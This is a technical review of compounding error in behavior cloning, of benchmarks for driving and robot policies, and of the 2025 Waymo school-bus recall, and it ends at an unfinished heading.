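Doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected number of mistakes but nearly quadruples the time off course. The upper bound on that time is about twice as large as the time itself because it treats every mistake as if it happened at the first step.

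Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems where the cost does grow quadratically and give a condition under which it doesn't. Let u be the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver can always get back to the lane centre within three steps, u is 3 and the extra cost is at most uTε, or 0.3 steps in the 100-step drive. However, ε now has to be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, including the off-centre ones. Behavior cloning doesn't train on those situations or measure errors in them, which is why the DAgger algorithm asks the expert to label them.

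Bagnell adds that T is best understood as how long one mistake can keep having effects, not as the total number of commands. An hour on the motorway involves 36,000 commands at ten a second, but if the car reliably returns to the lane centre within five seconds, the effective horizon for lane keeping is only about 50 commands. The effective horizon for taking the wrong exit is much longer.

### Why discrete actions are easier

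The quadratic bound takes ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how small the errors become with a given number of demonstrations, and found the problem milder than researchers had thought. Their analysis covers behavior cloning with log loss, the usual log-probability objective.

One way to measure copying error is p, the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, p is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. A low p on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the policy's own runs without an extra factor of T, the number of steps in a run. Log loss is well suited to keeping p low because the log-probabilities of the actions in a demonstration add up to the log-probability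 of the whole sequence, so training fits complete runs as well as single steps.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, R is 1 and the length of the task makes no difference. If the policy can earn a point at every step, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly.

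This doesn't contradict the T²ε bound, because longer demonstrations can lower ε. Suppose the drive in the example grows from 100 steps to 200 and ε halves to 0.0005. The chance of a mistake during the drive stays near 10%, and the expected time off course doubles to about 10 steps instead of quadrupling.

The result requires that the candidate policies include one that acts exactly like the expert, an assumption Bagnell considers generally far too strict. It also requires the policy to use the same network at every step, as nearly all practical ones do. Quadratic growth returns if each step has a separate, unrelated policy. It can also return if the expert's choices vary at random, which arguably describes a fleet of human drivers better. In that case, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of T, and letting the learner question the expert during training does not help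 without further assumptions.

The argument has a more basic problem when actions are steering angles or joint torques, because it counts disagreements and two real numbers almost never agree exactly. If the expert steers 2.000 degrees and the policy steers 2.003, that counts as a disagreement even though it is harmless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with the task of learning a curve from n exact samples. A learner can bring its typical error down to about 1/n, but in the worst case it still has a 100% chance of missing the exact value at a new point. That makes ε = 1 and the quadratic bound T², which is useless because the total loss over a drive of T steps cannot exceed T.

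Putting a bell curve around the predicted angle turns squared error into a form of log loss, but the guarantee still doesn't hold, because the policy has no chance of matching the expert's angle exactly. Rounding the actions to a fixed set, as some robot models do, makes exact agreement possible but leaves a rounding error at each step, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that such errors can grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach using a stability condition, which limits how far small differences in action can spread.

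### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a steady proportion over time. Formally, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that a one-off difference of size d between two runs leaves a difference of at most C × ρᵗ × d after t steps. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is roughly stable in this sense, but a broom balanced on a palm is not.

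Stability sounds like protection against compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it isn't enough, even if the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. They constructed a family of such tasks, all with smooth, consistent experts, in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to a small value e. For any method that returns a "simple" policy, there is a task in the family on which the policy's error in use is at least proportional to

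1.05ᵀ × e,

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may vary. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

A simple policy meets three conditions. It chooses its action from the current state alone, without using the time or memory of earlier states. Its average action varies smoothly with the state. Any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. The result holds for any training method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice and even methods that know the cost function.

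The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In each, the state is a pair of numbers x and y, and the action adds a number to each of them. With one choice of the authors' parameter, the systems are:

- System A: next x = 1.2x + 0.3y + action on x; next y = −0.3x + 0.6y + action on y
- System B: next x = −0.95x + 0.3y + action on x; next y = 0.6y + action on y

Both are stable when left alone. In system A, x would grow by 20% a step if y did not pull it back.

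In this part of the demonstrations, x starts at zero and both experts keep it there by adding −0.3y to it, while y shrinks by 40% a step, so the recordings from the two systems are the same. The experts differ only in how they would respond if x were not zero. Expert A would add −1.2x and expert B would add 0.95x. Each response cancels the deviation at once in that expert's own system but more than doubles it at every step in the other system.

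A learner that copies the −0.3y still has to guess a response to x, say a times x. Copying the −0.3y removes the pull from y that had kept system A stable. Each step multiplies a deviation in x by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. No value of a makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. The best compromise, a = −0.125, gives 1.075 and −1.075, so a deviation grows nearly 1,400-fold over 100 steps in either system. To ensure a deviation, half the runs begin in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated curve. The learner can only estimate that curve from a finite number of samples, and its error there pushes x away from zero.

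Reversing a car with and without a trailer roughly illustrates the difficulty. Recordings of perfectly straight reversing look much the same in both cases, but the initial steering needed to correct a drift is in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect because a reversing trailer is unstable, unlike the two systems in the proof. A learner that knew how its vehicle responds could rule out the wrong correction, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that their result depends on the learner not knowing this.

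They also trained policies on a system of this kind. During training, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the error when the policies acted by themselves rose. Over a long enough run, random actions did better than any of the learned policies because the system damped their effects.

### What escapes the exponential bound

A policy that breaks any one of the three conditions for simplicity can avoid the exponential growth in this construction. For example, suppose a deviation is known to double at each step, but it is unknown whether its sign also flips. A policy that alternates between adding and subtracting twice the deviation will eliminate it within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels it exactly. A policy with memory can use the system's response to its last action to work out the right correction. Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of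 the time, although in rare runs the deviation becomes very large before it disappears.

Diffusion policies can do something similar, because the spread of their actions can depend on the state. In the experiments, a diffusion policy had less compounding error than ordinary cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced it further. Diffusion is usually chosen because people do a task in several ways, but the expert here had only one. The authors call their evidence on complex policies preliminary. They also proved a weaker bound for a broad class of smooth random policies without memory. For these policies, the error in use can still shrink more slowly than the training error as data accumulates.

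More complex policies aren't enough to stop errors from growing in systems that are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which the expert keeps such a system under control. On these tasks, any method that learns only from the expert's recordings has an error in use at least about 2ᵀ times its training error, up to a fixed ceiling, where T is the number of steps in the task. This holds for policies of any kind, including those with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions for the length of the task.

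Sufficiently spread data removes the problem even for simple policies. At each step after the first, the expert's states must follow a smooth probability distribution that covers a region in every direction, with few states near the region's edge. If the expert also stabilizes the system, the policies are smooth and the training error is low enough, the error of plain behavior cloning in use grows only in proportion to T. The two systems in the proof do not meet this condition on the data because their demonstrations never leave the line x = 0. Demonstrations from a driver who always keeps to the exact centre of the lane would not meet it either.

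### Adding noise to the demonstrations

One way to spread the data is to disturb the expert on purpose. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple method. In some demonstrations, the machine adds a small random amount to each action before carrying it out, but records the action the expert intended. If the driver steers two degrees left and the machine turns the wheel three, it still records two. The car then drifts slightly, and the next few frames show how the driver corrects it.

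Training on an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations provably keeps the policy's squared error when it acts by itself to at most a constant times T times the squared training error, where T is the number of time steps. This holds even for an unstable system, provided the expert stabilizes it and both the system and the policies are smooth. The noise doesn't have to reach every possible state. It pushes the system furthest in the directions where small action errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples. The undisturbed demonstrations are needed because noise also shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs would have too few examples of the normal path.

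Zhang and colleagues tested the recipe on a simulated running "cheetah" and a simulated humanoid, with a trained policy as the expert. On the cheetah, adding enough noise performed about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected all the data at once, without running the learner. More noise helped up to a point. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one ruined performance at the higher noise level, where the typical disturbance was about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

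Random steering disturbances are hard to justify on a public road, but a developer can use them on a test track or in a simulator. A developer can also add similar disturbances to recorded drives, as ChauffeurNet did. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be undesirable for manipulation with highly dexterous robots.

### Does action chunking work because it prevents compounding?

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for action chunking. A policy that observes the state at every step can respond wrongly to its own last error and make it larger. During a chunk the policy can't respond, so the error shrinks if the system is stable when left alone. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% a step and the policy's response to each new observation could multiply it by five. A chunk of 16 steps is then long enough for the deviation to shrink overall, since 0.9¹⁶ × 5 is about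 0.93.

They prove more generally that, with long enough chunks, the squared error in use is at most a constant times the squared training error, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The theorem also assumes that the planned actions would stabilize some model of the system, though that model may be wrong.

For chunking to work, the robot has to execute the chunk of actions it predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 expert runs of a simulated task that requires hanging a tool precisely, and varied how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out before looking again. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions without executing them had only a limited effect. The policies commanded positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved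 the hand to each one. This controller makes the system roughly stable. On the simulated cheetah, which has no such controller, chunking made performance much worse.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that chunking reduces compounding error, but they find that it is often unnecessary to execute a series of actions without using new observations. They used 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose a new action at every step, using an observation from several steps earlier, matched or outperformed a chunked policy. One reason is that people react with a delay. In these recordings, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one or any other.

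In other settings, delay alone did not explain the whole benefit. A chunked policy also learns to predict each action from observations of different ages, which makes it behave like a group of slightly different policies. When Lazzati and colleagues picked the delay at random at each step, their policy performed as well as chunking in every simulated and real task they tried.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* by giving policies a longer record of past observations. Across four simulated and two real tasks, executing long sequences of actions without new observations mainly helped policies with a short record. Once the record was long enough, the policies that took in new observations most often did best. This is compatible with the exponential bound, which does not cover policies with memory. However, memory can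 make causal confusion more likely.

The stability assumption looks doubtful for much of manipulation. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested it on 12 simulated tasks by adding an error to one action, about the size of the policy's usual error, and measuring whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. The robot then either carried on with its planned actions or used a new observation at every step. In most states the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and new observations seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage. Engineers therefore can't rely on the system to absorb errors during blind execution, or on a cloned policy to correct them when it gets new observations.

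### Which assumptions fit cars and robot arms?

A car in its lane doesn't meet the stability condition for chunking, which requires the car's distance from the lane centre to shrink after a small heading error. The distance instead grows until somebody corrects it. Because this growth is steady rather than exponential, a short chunk may do little harm, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. A policy that outputs a path for a separate controller to follow comes closer to meeting the condition, for the same reason as a robot arm with position control.

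The assumption that the expert can recover fits ordinary driving well, since competent drivers correct small drifts all the time. The assumption fails when a mistake leads to a collision, because no later action can undo the collision and u becomes as large as the cost of everything that follows. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a car on a dry road, but less so when the tyres lose grip or another driver has to decide whether to give way. A large fleet records many positions within the lane, so its data may be well spread for lane keeping but contain very few examples close to the kerb.

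For a robot arm moving a cup through empty space, position control makes both stability and smoothness plausible. They are harder to assume during contact, where a tiny change in the action can produce a very different result. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to one side, for example, may push the cup away instead of grasping it. Zhang and colleagues expect their results on noise to extend to systems that are smooth in pieces, but their proof does not cover such systems. If the cup falls and breaks, the robot cannot recover, just as a car cannot recover from a crash.

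Measured growth is usually much slower than in the worst-case theorems. In Goyal's human demonstrations of four standard tasks, the median deviation grew by about 0.9% a step when picking and placing a can, 1.7% when fitting a square nut, and at least 2% when hanging a tool, compared with 5% in the exponential bound. Much of this growth came in the first few steps, so applying these rates to a whole task would overstate the total. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, and found that its shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk once they put the rewards on a common scale.

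These results suggest that exponential growth is something developers should test for, but not what normally happens with a cloned policy. Slow growth can still cause a failure. At 2% a step, a 5-millimetre error reaches 8 millimetres in 24 steps, which matters a great deal at the edge of a shelf, though little in the middle.

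## Why do standard tests pass policies that later fail?

Steering errors do not build up in open-loop tests, but developers still rely on these tests because they are quick and repeatable. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that closed-loop evaluation in the CARLA simulator takes hours per model, and that the same model's score can vary by about five points out of 100.

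### How open-loop tests score a plan

The traditional measure is displacement error, the distance between where the policy plans to be and where the human driver went. If a plan is 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres off after one, two, three and four seconds, its average displacement error is 0.75 metres and its final displacement error is 1.5 metres.

Guan and colleagues point out that these errors often don't show whether a policy avoids collisions, obeys traffic rules or recovers from its own mistakes. A policy can even score well without seeing the road. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. This is possible because a car usually keeps moving much as it was.

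Wang and colleagues also compared displacement error with closed-loop driving, using published results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. The planner with the lowest displacement error, UniAD, had the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation between error and score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that planners with lower errors always scored higher. With only seven planners, a correlation this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43).

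NAVSIM, the benchmark on which developers now mainly compare end-to-end driving models, checks what a plan would lead to instead of how closely it matches the human's. The policy receives one moment from a recorded drive and produces a four-second plan. NAVSIM then simulates the car following that plan while the recorded traffic replays around it. The score is

collision × road × (5 × margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

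The collision and road terms are 1 unless the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, when they can drop to 0. The other terms measure the time to a possible collision, progress along the route and smoothness. A safe, smooth plan that makes 80% of the expected progress scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92, but the same plan would score 0 if a wheel went over the kerb.

The second version of NAVSIM adds checks on things such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. It also tests a second plan, using images rendered in advance near where the human driver was four seconds later. Neither version shows the policy a view that its own plan led to.

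### Can models that score well on NAVSIM make a turn?

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading driving models can make an ordinary right-angle turn. Its 269 turns come from three photorealistic simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, which reconstruct scenes from real drives and show the policy the view from wherever it has driven. A turn counts as a failure if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light does not count.

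Four released models produced successful plans for 86–95% of 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. In closed loop, those four and two other released models passed an average of 36% of turns, even though the pass rule was more lenient.

| Model | NAVSIM score (version 2) | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
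|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The human figures come from replaying the original drive, which does not react to the extra vehicles that HUGSIM inserts.

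NAVSIM's turn samples are easier than they look. In about half of them, the car is already turning, and nearly every plan continues the turn. A plan that fails to turn can also avoid a penalty, because four seconds is often too short for the car to run off the far side of the junction. In one sample, a plan that went straight at the start of a right turn scored 0.95, compared with 0.98 for a plan that turned.

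Unfamiliar simulators explain part of the gap. The four released models whose developers had trained or reported results on one of the simulators did best there, but they still passed only 54–68% of its turns. Poor driving in general does not explain the gap for most models. The models garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR passed 87–91% of the straight stretches on Odyssey that were as long as the turns. Other traffic was seldom the problem, since collisions with vehicles made up only about a tenth of the failures.

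To find out where the turns went wrong, Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns passed from some starts and failed from others. Passing and failing runs hardly differed on the approach to the junction. Five metres into the junction, however, the failing car's heading was further from the human path than the passing car's in 82% of the pairs they compared.

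The researchers then took turns that each model normally passed and rotated the car four degrees at the junction entry. Rotating it towards the outside of the turn made WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44 turns. Rotating it towards the inside made garage fail 3 of 17 and a model the researchers had trained themselves fail 5 of 27. The opposite rotation caused no failures in any of the models, and moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused only one in 176 runs. Because the models were not all sensitive to the same direction of rotation, there may be no single mechanism behind the failures.

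In a second experiment, the researchers took failed turns and rotated each new plan to correct the car's heading error. The corrections were typically less than two degrees and rescued 36 of 71 turns. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued three. A car on the road could not use this correction, because it relies on knowing the path the human driver took, but the result suggests that many failures come from small heading errors that the model doesn't correct enough.

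This is a fairly direct example of compounding error. When garage planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. The study does not establish why the models correct too little.

Closed-loop testing might not have exposed the problem either, because an overall score can hide it. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on the full HUGSIM benchmark, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%. Most HUGSIM scenarios contain extra vehicles, some of them programmed to steer at the car, and the score mainly reflects how the model reacts to them.

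### Training a model to turn

Gao and colleagues also trained a model to turn. They started with the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and retrained 5% of its parameters. On AlpaSim, the pass rate rose from 19% to 51% after training on ordinary driving logs, then to 76% after a DAgger stage, in which the model drove in simulation and learned from labels showing the way back to the human driver's line. Over both stages, the pass rate rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the model had trained on neither. Many Odyssey scenes come from the same drives as the AlpaSim training scenes, but the model did not do measurably better on those scenes.

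The DAgger stage also introduced hand-written rules for speed. Removing those rules had no measurable effect on turning, but removing the training samples collected while the model was driving lowered the pass rates by 9 to 15 points.

Next, the researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to return. These recovery data resemble the disturbed demonstrations that help in theory and in simple simulated tasks. The model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control model trained for equally long without new data. But on ordinary turns it did no better than the control on any of the three benchmarks, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

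The model had learned to steer back by following the route in its input, which on Odyssey can lie metres outside the lane. Of 12 Odyssey turns it had driven cleanly before the recovery training, it drove only 2 cleanly afterwards. With an accurate route, it drove 11 cleanly. The researchers then shifted the route at random during training to discourage this shortcut. Driving on Odyssey improved, but a control with the same amount of extra training improved by about as much. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, so they don't rule out a benefit from recovery data in other systems, but they show why a developer needs a matched control before crediting new data with an improvement.

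### Do open-loop scores carry any information?

NAVSIM scores are much better than displacement error at predicting which planners drive well. Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90 (p = 0.002). Of the individual terms in the NAVSIM score, progress along the route had the highest correlation, at 0.83. The collision term's correlation was only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored at least 97.8% on it.

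The rankings differed most for SafeDrive, which had the best collision and road scores but came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower ranks to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because the version of the Bench2Drive score they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately.

The eight planners also differ in size, sensors and training data, and any of these differences may make a model do better on both benchmarks. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the best planner is good enough. SparseDriveV2 came second on NAVSIM and first on Bench2Drive, but it still committed an infraction or failed to finish on 30% of the routes. Rankings are less dependable among planners with similar scores. In the LaWanle study, garage had the lowest NAVSIM score of the four models with a version 2 result, but it passed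 slightly more Odyssey turns than the other three.

Open-loop results are probably most useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues report that Waymo researchers found a power-law relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates as they increased data and computing power within one family of models. A team enlarging such a model can therefore use open-loop loss as a rough guide to progress. The relationship broke down across different designs.

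Open-loop testing can also be too coarse for choosing which copy of a model to release. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) saved a copy of a planner called Pluto after each pass through its training data. The copy from pass 24 had the best open-loop score, but the one from pass 18 drove best among simulated traffic that reacted to it. They also compared copies from four training runs that differed only in random seed. Within a given type of scene, open-loop scores differed by at most about 2 percentage points, while closed-loop scores could differ by more than 10.

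### When an update undoes earlier skills

Developers keep retraining a planner after release, and each update can make it worse at something it used to do well. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives that comes with a simulator. They divided the recordings into seven groups by type of scene and retrained two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on one group at a time. They tried four ways of updating each planner in three set-ups, 24 runs in total.

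None of the 24 final versions was measurably better in closed loop than the planner it started from. All 12 PlanTF runs ended with lower average scores. Across those runs, the updated planners failed 146 tests that the original had passed, and passed 56 that the original had failed.

Six of the 12 PlanTF runs would have passed an open-loop check that accepted any update with a lower average displacement error. Six would also have passed a similar check based on eight-second plans, for a total of seven different runs across the two checks. All seven had lower closed-loop scores than the original, but only three of the drops were too large to be explained by the choice of test scenes.

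The open-loop checks did detect the worst collapse. When one version of Diffusion Planner finished its training on a group labelled "stationary", its closed-loop score fell from 0.823 to 0.318 and its average displacement error on the other six groups rose by about eight metres. Mixing in 512 stored examples from each earlier group prevented almost all of the damage, and the final score was 0.828.

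The main closed-loop test had only 56 scenes and could easily have missed a modest improvement, so the researchers tested eight of the final versions on 630 scenes. All eight scored below the original. But the study doesn't show that updates to commercial systems usually make them worse, because the researchers had trained the original PlanTF themselves and its score of 0.528 was low. The practical lesson is to test every update in closed loop against the version in service, and to count the scenes that the old version passed and the new one fails, since a stable average can hide many such losses.

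### Robot benchmarks that repeat the training tasks

Robot benchmarks usually run the policy in closed loop, but they can still miss failures if the test scenes are nearly the same as the training scenes. LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models, has this problem. It consists of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies with the same objects, instructions and backgrounds as the training demonstrations. Only the starting positions change, and by too little for a person to notice.

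The models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard benchmark, but they nearly always failed in a test that made larger changes, either moving the objects or changing the task itself. The best result with moved objects was 38%, for π0.5 on one group of tasks where OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%.

In some failures, the robot seemed to replay a memorized movement. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made almost the same motion as before. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but not one after the other. This last failure is less surprising, because learning a new combination is harder than coping with a small disturbance.

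Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the scene at a time and tested ten models. The success rates of three of them show how much the results depend on the kind of change:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
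| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera. Some tests moved it up to twice as far away or swung it tens of degrees around the scene, and an engineer would probably expect to retrain a robot after a change that large. Other tests turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, which could happen if someone knocked it by accident.

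A policy can also score well on reworded instructions while ignoring them. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one, because the scene alone identified the task. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to pick up the original object.

More varied training data helped with some changes. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 new demonstrations, which they generated with the same kinds of variation as their tests. Success after camera changes rose from 56% to 93%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 22% to 30%.

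### Have newer models solved the problem?

Newer models are much more robust on average. π0 scored 54% on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark, while *CogACT2* (2026) lists 84% for π0's successor, π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the ABot-M0 model succeeded in 97% of standard LIBERO trials and 80% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants.

An average score over several kinds of change can hide a near-total failure on one of them. Camera changes remain a common weakness. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 88% on LIBERO-Plus overall, but only 61% when the camera moved. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose score did not drop when the researchers reworded the instructions, but fell from 89% to 10% when they changed the camera position.

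*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to faults in the robot's sensors and controls. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths to seven models, in 93,800 trials including undisturbed ones. Success rates fell from 79–97% without a disturbance to 40–63% with one. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average, followed by errors in the measured position of the gripper.

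The models had quite different weaknesses. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed trials. When the researchers added distracting text to the instruction, AVA-VLA failed almost every time, even at the mildest setting, while GR00T-N1.7 kept most of its performance. OpenVLA-OFT failed in the same way as AVA-VLA, so it does not ignore language completely. The overall percentages depend on the type and strength of the disturbances the researchers chose, so they are not estimates of how often a robot would fail at work.

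*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept every task the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, for example by shifting the camera mount, altering the table height or wearing down the gripper pads. Some of these changes are likely to develop slowly in a working robot, after it has passed its tests. Across nine models, the success rate fell from 93% to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest. Training on varied images did not help with faults that left the camera's view unchanged.

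## What has it cost to discover driving failures on public roads?

In September 2025, Waymo sent its driverless taxis a software release that made some of them set off again after stopping for a school bus, while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Drivers have to stay stopped then because children may be crossing the road. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. The failure is unusually well documented because manufacturers have to explain each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes their explanations.

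### How an update led cars to pass school buses

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

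The feature was older than the release and had not caused this behavior before, so the fault came from the combination of the two. A test of the prediction method alone could easily have missed it, since the new predictions may well have been better on average. A closed-loop test would have had a better chance of catching it if the simulated car had to wait beside a loading bus for a realistic length of time, and if Waymo compared the result with that of the previous release. The retrained planners in *Continual Drive* similarly failed scenes that the original versions had passed. Waymo did not say in its report which tests the August release had gone through.

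| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
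| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 driving systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's mistake |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's monitoring detected the first event, but its engineers identified the cause only in October, while analysing a rise in such events. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, it drove roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the rollout, or 1.3 million miles per citation. An average American would take about a century to drive that distance. The figure is only a rough guide to how much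 ordinary test driving Waymo might have needed to find the problem by chance, because citations undercount the events and school buses are on the road for only a few hours a day.

NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta. The car approached a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus. It passed close to children getting off on one side and went by the extended stop arm on the other. Given the fleet's mileage, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

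The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal school bus passings by Waymo cars and asked the company to keep its cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to stop operating near schools, according to the district's account in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. All the affected cars had been running the new software for two weeks by the time the Safety Board decided on the recall, so the recall mainly disclosed a repair Waymo had already made.

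### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Driverless taxis can get advice from a person over a data link when their software cannot reliably identify what the sensors detect. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which the advice was wrong.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it first. Three vehicles behind the bus overtook it in the next lane. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle drove past, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo car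 followed. There was no collision, and the weather was clear.

This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly and had sent the assistant the right question, but one wrong answer was enough to let it proceed. Waymo could require a second opinion whenever an answer would let a car pass a possible school bus, though cars would then wait longer in traffic. When the NTSB published the account in March 2026, it had not determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant gave that answer. A runtime monitor that hands doubtful cases to a person has the same weakness, because in those cases it is only as reliable as the person's reply.

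### Did the fix work?

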